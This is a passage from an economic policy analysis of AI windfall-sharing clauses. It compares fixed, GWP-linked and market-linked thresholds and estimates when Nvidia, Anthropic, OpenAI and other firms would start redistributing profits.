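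Reported profit can even fall when a company's share price rises. Anthropic's accounts showed a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to the rising value of its stock. The company had borrowed through notes that investors could convert into shares, and as the shares gained value it had to record a larger liability. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. A trigger based on reported profit would have counted the rise in share value as a loss unless the drafters had excluded such items.

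The additions would cost Anthropic no cash. At the first milestone, 2% of Anthropic would be about 384 million shares worth $48 billion. Paying that amount in cash would take about two-fifths of the $117 billion Anthropic expects to keep from its listing and private sale, and it has other uses for that money. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. Zinner puts all of Anthropic's contractual commitments at about $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026.

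Because Anthropic would pay in shares, a later fall in the share price could not leave the company with a debt. The fund would share the loss with other shareholders.

Like the fund in Sanders's bill, though, this one would struggle to turn shares into money for displaced workers, because Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends, according to Mowshowitz. Large sales could lower the share price and would compete with Anthropic's own share sales when it next needed capital. The fund's shares are non-voting, but shares of this class generally gain a vote when an unrelated buyer acquires them.

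### What the steps cost other stockholders

Each milestone is a notch because the board may issue the whole 2% once the share price qualifies, but none of it when the price is just below the milestone. If the fund gave its new shares away immediately, a share worth $124.50 would fall only to about $122.06, a loss of about 2%. The pre-issue price would have to reach about $127 before stockholders were as well off as they were just below the milestone. Under one reading of OpenAI's warrant, the equivalent loss is about 9%.

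Managers have little chance of avoiding a milestone by holding the share price down. They would have to keep the closing price at or below the milestone on at least 31 of every 120 trading days, while stockholders and employees wanted it to rise. Other stockholders are diluted only when shares leave the fund, which may be years after a milestone. This delay keeps the plan's cost to investors low, but it also makes the benefit to the public uncertain.

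Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic's Job Is to Build Better AI*, makes the opposite objection, that the company should concentrate on its technology and leave the "public good" alone. Some investors surely agree. But Anthropic stated on the cover of its S-1 that it weighs other interests besides theirs, and the shares still sold above the expected price range. The cost to them is also modest compared with the uncertainty they accepted in the share price, which moved by more than 2% on the second day of trading.

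### A fixed price or a moving baseline

The baseline of $83 never changes, so an ordinary return will eventually push the share price past a milestone, especially if the company pays no dividends and stockholders' whole return comes from the share price. At 10% a year, the normal return in the earlier examples, the price would pass the first milestone of $124.50 in a little over four years and the next in eight and a half. Even if the price only kept up with inflation of 3%, it would reach the first milestone in about 14 years.

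The table shows how the first milestone would move if the baseline followed world output or the stock market instead, assuming output grows by 5% a year and the market by 10%.

| Baseline | First milestone after 5 years | After 10 years | When a share rising 10% a year reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $83 | $124.50 | $124.50 | 4.3 years |
| Follows world output | $159 | $203 | 8.7 years |
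| Follows the stock market | $201 | $323 | Never |

A baseline that follows the stock market comes closest to measuring an extraordinary gain, because it exempts what investors could have earned elsewhere. But if the market fell by half and Anthropic's shares fell by only a fifth, to about $66, the baseline would be $41.50 and the shares would have passed the first milestone, even though everyone who bought at the offer price had lost money. The baseline would also fail if AI enriched the stock market as a whole, because Anthropic's shares could triple along with the market and the fund would receive nothing extra, while people who own no shares fell further behind.

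Tying the milestones to world output would make them steadier and take account of people who own no shares, but they would rise fastest in an AI boom, as would a profit threshold tied to GWP. A fixed price is simple, and anyone can check it. It may lead to sharing too early, but that costs investors little when each step takes 2%. If each step took more, the error would cost them more, and Anthropic could raise the milestones by a set percentage each year, which investors could calculate in advance. Such an adjustment can quickly put the public's share out of reach, however, as the 20% yearly rise in OpenAI's caps shows.

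## When redistribution would begin under different baselines

Based on accounts from late 2026, Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, would already owe money under some of these baselines but would be years away from owing anything under others. OpenAI would owe nothing under any profit-based test but would lose half its equity under Sanders's sales-based test.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects gross world product (GWP) to pass $128 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart of the IMF's October forecasts. At $128 trillion, a threshold of 0.1% of GWP is $128 billion, 0.25% is $320 billion and 1% is $1.28 trillion. The 1% threshold has risen by about half since 2018, when it was $858 billion.

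### Seven companies under seven tests

The table applies each test to five established companies and two AI developers. For the established companies, it uses profits for 2025 or the closest fiscal year, and 2025 GWP of $118.2 trillion from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). For OpenAI and Anthropic, it uses the most recent valuations and results from earlier sections. The normal return is 10% of the equity and debt in a company's accounts, and the sales test counts only sales by AI businesses, as Sanders's bill does.

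| Company | 0.1% of GWP | 1% of GWP | $1tn profit a year | 120% of average profit over four years | 10% return on capital | $200m of AI sales | Company value of $1tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alphabet | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, narrowly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apple | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
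| Saudi Aramco | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Four American companies had pre-tax profits above 0.1% of gross world product, which was $118 billion in 2025. Alphabet earned about $159 billion, Nvidia $141 billion, Apple $133 billion and Microsoft $124 billion. At the 2020 schedule's 1% rate for this bracket, the four would together have owed about $0.8 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company above this line in 2018.

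Saudi Aramco shows why the contract has to specify whether profit is measured before or after tax. The company earned about $106 billion after tax in 2024, just below 0.1% of that year's GWP, but about $200 billion before tax, well above that level. Apple does not meet the past-profits test, despite being far more profitable than most companies in history, because it was almost as profitable four years earlier.

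### What Nvidia would owe

Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported a net profit of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. The 2020 schedule uses yearly profit before tax, so the figure needs two conversions:

- Nvidia expected a tax rate of 16% to 18% for the year, according to the results that NVIDIA (2026) published in August. At 17%, a net profit of $65.3 billion corresponds to $78.7 billion before tax.
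- Four such quarters make $315 billion, which is 0.246% of GWP.
- Nvidia owes nothing on the first $128 billion and 1% of the other $187 billion, or about $1.9 billion.

The estimated pre-tax profit is close to the $77.5 billion in operating income that NVIDIA reported for the quarter. Using a tax rate of 16% or 18% would change the payment by less than $50 million.

The payment would be about 0.6% of Nvidia's profit, too small to matter much to the company or the public. In the same quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, 15 times what it would owe for the whole year.

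The result depends heavily on the baseline. The next table applies a 20% marginal rate to the same $315 billion, so only the threshold varies.

| Threshold | Level | Owed at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% return on capital | $26bn | $58bn |
| 120% of average profit over the past four years | $79bn | $47bn |
| 0.1% of GWP | $128bn | $37bn |
| 0.25% of GWP | $320bn | Nothing |
| A fixed $1tn | $1tn | Nothing |
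| 1% of GWP | $1.28tn | Nothing |

Nvidia is just below the 0.25% threshold from *The intelligence dividend* and may pass it within months. The company forecast sales of about $130 billion for the following quarter. At the same operating margin, it would make about $87 billion in profit that quarter, or $348 billion a year, and would pay $5.6 billion a year.

The capital baseline produces the largest payment because Nvidia needs little capital. Its equity and debt came to $262 billion in July. This understates the capital that investors have at stake, since accounts leave out most of the value of past research and don't record what new shareholders pay to buy shares from existing ones. Investors valued Nvidia at more than $4 trillion at the end of 2025, so a baseline of 10% of market value would exceed $400 billion, and Nvidia would owe nothing on a profit of $315 billion. But a market-value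 baseline is circular, because the share price already includes the rent that the clause is supposed to capture.

Share buybacks also lower a capital baseline. Nvidia spent $39 billion on its own shares in the first half of the year. If it had kept the money, its threshold under a clause that exempts a 10% return on capital would have been $3.9 billion higher. This would give a company some reason to hoard cash, provided the cash earned less than 10%.

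### How long Nvidia would take to reach 1% of GWP

Nvidia's profit would have to quadruple to reach $1.28 trillion, and the threshold will rise in the meantime. If P is profit today, T the threshold today, g the yearly growth of profit and w the yearly growth of GWP, the number of years is:

n = ln(T / P) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + w))

In April the IMF expected world output in dollars to rise from $126.3 trillion in 2026 to $158.4 trillion in 2031, or about 4.6% a year. If output grows at that rate, Nvidia would reach the threshold 7.9 years after the autumn of 2026 (in 2034) if its profit grew by 25% a year, 3.9 years after (in 2030) at 50%, and 2.2 years after (in late 2028) at 100%. Profit would be running at the required annual pace by those dates, but a clause that waits for a full year of such profit would start up to a year later.

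Each of these growth rates has some support in Nvidia's history. *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements* gives pre-tax profits of $33.8 billion, $84.0 billion and $141.5 billion for the fiscal years that ended in January 2024, 2025 and 2026, so profit grew by 148% and then by 68%. If the company meets its sales forecast, profit will grow by about 117% in the current year, to about $307 billion.

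Nvidia expects sales to grow by about 75% in the next fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If profit grew as fast, the company would earn about $537 billion, or 0.4% of GWP. Three more years at that pace would be more than enough to reach 1%, which would happen in the middle of 2029. Nvidia benefits from a confident forecast, which supports its share price and encourages customers to order early, but it also has better information about those orders than anyone else.

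Finding enough buyers for the chips is the harder problem. At its current margin, Nvidia would need sales of about $1.9 trillion a year to earn 1% of GWP in profit. Nearly all of its sales go to data centres, so their owners would have to spend about 1.5% of world output every year on one supplier. They would keep doing so only if AI brought in enough money to pay for it. High margins also give customers a reason to design their own chips. Growth of 50% or more for several years is possible, but the recent past is weak evidence for it.

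Governments may intervene before a company's profit reaches the threshold, as the US government did with the Bell System, whose sales peaked at about 0.4% of world output. Nvidia's quarterly sales of $115.8 billion, annualized, equal 0.36% of world output. At the forecast $130 billion, they would equal 0.41%, about the same as Bell's peak, while Nvidia's profit is still only a quarter of the way to the threshold.

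The wait matters because a company can earn large profits during it. If Nvidia's profit grew by 50% a year, it would earn about $2.6 trillion from 2026 to 2029 and owe $20 billion of it under the 2020 schedule. With a 20% rate that started at 0.25% of GWP, it would owe $238 billion.

### A threshold that moves

The dates depend on how fast the world economy grows, how the parties convert other currencies into dollars, and whether they look at one year's profit or several. The table shows how many years Nvidia's profit would take to reach 1% of GWP in each case.

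| Assumption | Profit grows 25% a year | 50% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stays at $1.28tn | 6.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| GWP grows 4.6% a year | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| GWP grows 8% a year | 9.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| GWP grows 15% a year | 16.8 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| GWP grows 30% a year | Never | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| GWP at purchasing power parity | 11.2 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Four-year average of profit | 9.6 | 5.3 | 3.3 |

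If a company's profit doubles every year, the choice of assumption about the denominator moves the date redistribution begins by little more than a year. If profit grows 25% a year, the choice moves the date by a decade or means redistribution never begins. The denominator therefore matters much more to drafters who expect steady growth than to those who expect an explosive rise in one company's profit.

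The 8% case is plausible, since GWP rose by about that much between 2025 and 2026. Most of the increase was inflation. *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%* (耿 and 刘, 2026), a Chinese news report on the IMF's October forecasts, gives real growth of 3.1% and worldwide inflation of 4.7% for 2026, and forecasts of 3.4% and 4.1% for 2027. A threshold stated as a share of GWP rises with prices as well as output, which is fair to the company because its profit rises with prices too.

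The world economy has never grown by 15% or 30% a year. Growth that fast would probably require AI to do much of the world's work, and Nvidia or another supplier could then be growing much faster than 25%. The "never" in the table therefore applies to a world where AI transforms the economy but this company captures a shrinking part of the gain.

#### Market exchange rates or purchasing power

The $128 trillion figure converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity instead adjusts for price differences between countries. A haircut in India costs far less than one in the United States, so conversion at market rates makes India's output look smaller than it is. In April, the IMF put GWP for 2026 at $222.8 trillion on the adjusted measure, which would make the 1% threshold $2.23 trillion.

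The choice of baseline already matters at the 0.1% threshold. If world output is adjusted for price differences between countries, that threshold was $210 billion in 2025, and none of the four American companies crossed it. Nvidia has since passed it, but would owe $0.9 billion a year, compared with $1.9 billion without the adjustment.

Market rates suit a windfall clause better, because the company earns and pays in currencies exchanged at those rates. Purchasing power parity would make sense for comparing the company's wealth with people's living standards. A contract that mentions only "gross world product" leaves the parties room to dispute which measure applies, and the two differ by more than 70%. The 2020 proposal appears to have used both. Its 2018 figure of $85.8 trillion is at market rates, but the OECD publishes its long-term forecasts, including the $268 trillion for 2060, at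 purchasing power parity. If the ratio between the two measures were the same in 2060 as it is today, the company in that example would owe about $710 billion instead of $488 billion.

Market rates also have a drawback, because they make the threshold move with the dollar. The United States produces $32.6 trillion of the $128 trillion. If every other currency rose by 10% against the dollar, GWP would rise to about $137.5 trillion and the 1% threshold would rise by $95 billion, even if output had not changed. Averaging exchange rates over several years would reduce this effect.

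#### Revisions

The IMF also revises its estimates. In October 2025, it forecast world output of $123.6 trillion for 2026 (IMF, 2025). It raised that estimate to $126.3 trillion in April 2026 and to more than $128 trillion in October. These revisions raised the 1% threshold for 2026 by about $44 billion, which would cut the payment from a company above the threshold by more than $8 billion.

Estimates of a year's world output are revised long after the year ends. O'Keefe and colleagues used $85.8 trillion for 2018, and the IMF now gives $87.2 trillion. A contract could name one edition, such as the first published after the year ends, and treat it as final. Otherwise a signatory could reopen old payments whenever a statistical office revised output upward.

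#### One good year or an average

A single strong year can reflect a shortage that soon ends, so a clause might use average profit instead. Nvidia's profit crossed 0.1% of GWP in the fiscal year to January 2026, but its four-year average was only $66 billion because it earned about $4 billion in the first year. On current forecasts, the average will cross that threshold a year later. At the 1% threshold, averaging would delay the start of redistribution by one to two years, which seems a reasonable trade-off for ignoring a brief spike.

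Annualising one quarter goes to the other extreme. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia's pre-tax profit of $69.9 billion included a gain of $15.9 billion on shares it owned in other companies. Multiplying that quarter by four would have counted the gain as $64 billion a year. Over the first half of the year, such gains made up $23.7 billion of the $141.4 billion in pre-tax profit. A clause that counts these gains makes a chipmaker pay when shares it owns rise, even if it sells none of them, and would have to give the chipmaker credit when they fall.

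If the baseline is instead an average over a moving four-year window, the obligation shrinks over time. Suppose Nvidia's profit stayed at $307 billion from the current year on. The threshold would rise from $79 billion to $170 billion next year, $252 billion the year after and $319 billion in the third year, when the company would owe nothing. Under a moving baseline like this, a company keeps owing only if its profit grows by about 8% a year indefinitely.

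### What heavy capital spending does to profit

When a company buys chips, it spreads the expense over several years, but the seller records its profit immediately. Suppose a cloud company pays Nvidia $100 billion for chips and writes them off evenly over five years. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its sales after the direct cost of making the chips, so it records $75 billion of gross profit at once. The buyer deducts only $20 billion in the first year. Their combined profit therefore rises by $55 billion that year, before counting anything the chips earn.

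If spending continues, the deductions accumulate. Suppose a company earns $200 billion a year before the cost of chips and buys $150 billion of them every year. If the new chips have not yet increased its earnings, its reported profit falls from $170 billion in the first year to $140 billion, $110 billion, $80 billion and finally $50 billion. With a threshold of $128 billion, it would owe money only in the first two years. If it deducted the full cost of each year's purchases at once, its profit would be $50 billion every year, and it would never owe anything.

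Alphabet, for example, spent about $91 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 but deducted only about $21 billion for wear and tear. Its pre-tax profit was $159 billion, above 0.1% of GWP. If it had deducted all of that spending immediately, its profit would have been about $89 billion, well below that threshold.

Neither figure is right for every purpose. Immediate deduction protects investment better, as the earlier single-project examples showed, but it lets a company put off sharing for as long as it keeps expanding, which could be many years in an AI boom. Using reported profit starts payments sooner but gives managers some room to choose when they begin. If the company in the example wrote its chips off over three years instead of five, its first-year profit would fall from $170 billion to $150 billion. A clause based on reported profit should therefore fix the write-off period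 in advance.

Nvidia doesn't have this problem, because other companies own the data centres. In the first half of the fiscal year, its capital spending was $4.4 billion, about 2.5% of its sales, and it spent almost ten times as much on shares in other companies.

A company can report profit before it collects the cash. In the quarter to July, Nvidia earned $71.5 billion before tax but took in only $24.1 billion of cash from its operations, partly because the amount customers owed it grew by $22.3 billion. Such a company could easily pay 1% of its profit, but at a 50% rate it could owe more than it had collected. A clause with high rates would therefore need to let signatories pay in instalments or in shares.

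### OpenAI, where profit and value disagree

OpenAI sold about $13 billion of services in 2025, 65 times the $200 million threshold in Sanders's bill. Under that bill it would owe half of its equity, worth about $426 billion at its valuation of $852 billion if the tax did not depress the price. Under each of the profit tests it would owe nothing, because it loses money. It has not reached a threshold of $1 trillion in company value, but would if its valuation rose by about 17%.

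When a profit clause would begin to redistribute money depends on forecasts that come mostly from the company. OpenAI did not expect a yearly profit until 2029, and it had a reason to be optimistic because it was raising money from investors. Suppose it earns $10 billion that year and its profit then doubles every year. If GWP grows by 4.6% a year, OpenAI's profit would first exceed 0.1% of GWP in 2034 and 1% in 2037. Under Bostrom's fixed threshold of $1 trillion, sharing would start in 2036. Under the European rule, which treats an average loss as zero, OpenAI would owe a third of its first $10 billion in 2029, when it had only begun to recover its past losses.

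At a 10% normal return, OpenAI has to earn about $85 billion a year to justify its $852 billion valuation, if the profits start now and stay level. If they start in ten years, it has to earn about $221 billion a year from then on. That would be 0.11% of GWP in 2036, barely enough to enter the lowest bracket of the 2020 schedule. These figures are averages over success and failure, so profits in the successful outcomes must be much larger. Even so, investors can value OpenAI at this price without considering a profit of 1% of GWP likely.

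By the same arithmetic, a company value of $1 trillion corresponds to a constant profit of $100 billion a year, a tenth of Bostrom's ceiling of $1 trillion in annual profit. A threshold of "a trillion dollars" is therefore ambiguous unless the clause specifies company value or annual profit.

Redistribution from Anthropic would begin under some baselines but not others. Its value of almost $2.2 trillion is more than twice the $1 trillion threshold. It would owe nothing on reported profit, because its accounts showed a loss of about $80 billion. But its adjusted operating profit was running at about $7.4 billion a year, and on that figure it would owe about $2.4 billion under the European rule. It would still owe nothing under a capital baseline, because a 10% return on the $117 billion from its listing and private sale alone would be $11.7 billion, which is more than its adjusted profit.

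### Which companies count as AI companies

If a clause covered only companies that develop leading AI models and sell little else, none would yet have had to share profits at any profit threshold in the table. If Anthropic's adjusted profit doubled every year, it would cross 0.1% of GWP in 2031 and 1% in 2034. If the clause also covered chipmakers, Nvidia would already have made a small first payment for the fiscal year to January 2026. At the 0.1% threshold, including chipmakers therefore brings the starting date forward by about five years, a larger change than most of the assumptions about GWP make.

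There is a good case for including Nvidia, since part of what developers spend on computing power becomes its profit. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in sales in the latest quarter. If the clause counted only the same share of Nvidia's profit, that would still be about $293 billion a year, and Nvidia would owe nearly as much as if all its profit counted.

For cloud companies, when redistribution would begin depends on how much of their profit comes from AI. Alphabet still earns most of its money from advertising, which uses AI but existed long before today's models. If the clause excluded more than about a quarter of Alphabet's 2025 profit, the rest would be below 0.1% of GWP. Apple would fall below that level if the clause excluded 11% of its profit, and Microsoft if it excluded 5%. Each company divides its shared costs among its own businesses, so managers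 could easily move this much profit outside the clause. Counting all profit, as the 2020 proposal does, removes the incentive to do this, but it also charges some companies for gains that have little to do with AI.

Saudi Aramco is the clearest example. The IMF expects the average oil price to be about 41% higher in 2026 than in 2025 because of the conflict in the Middle East, while disrupted shipping reduces how much oil some Gulf producers can sell. Oil companies elsewhere could therefore cross a past-profits baseline because of a war. That would matter only if they had signed an AI windfall clause, which they have little reason to do. Companies that use AI heavily without selling it have just as strong an incentive not to sign.

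Some owners of AI capital may not look like AI companies. In August, Nvidia announced partnerships with six investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. If the resulting funds owned the equipment and earned 10% on it, their combined profit would be $50 billion a year. That is well below 0.1% of GWP even if one fund owned everything, and the money would probably be spread across several. A threshold applied to each company separately would never capture this profit, however much computing power the funds owned together.
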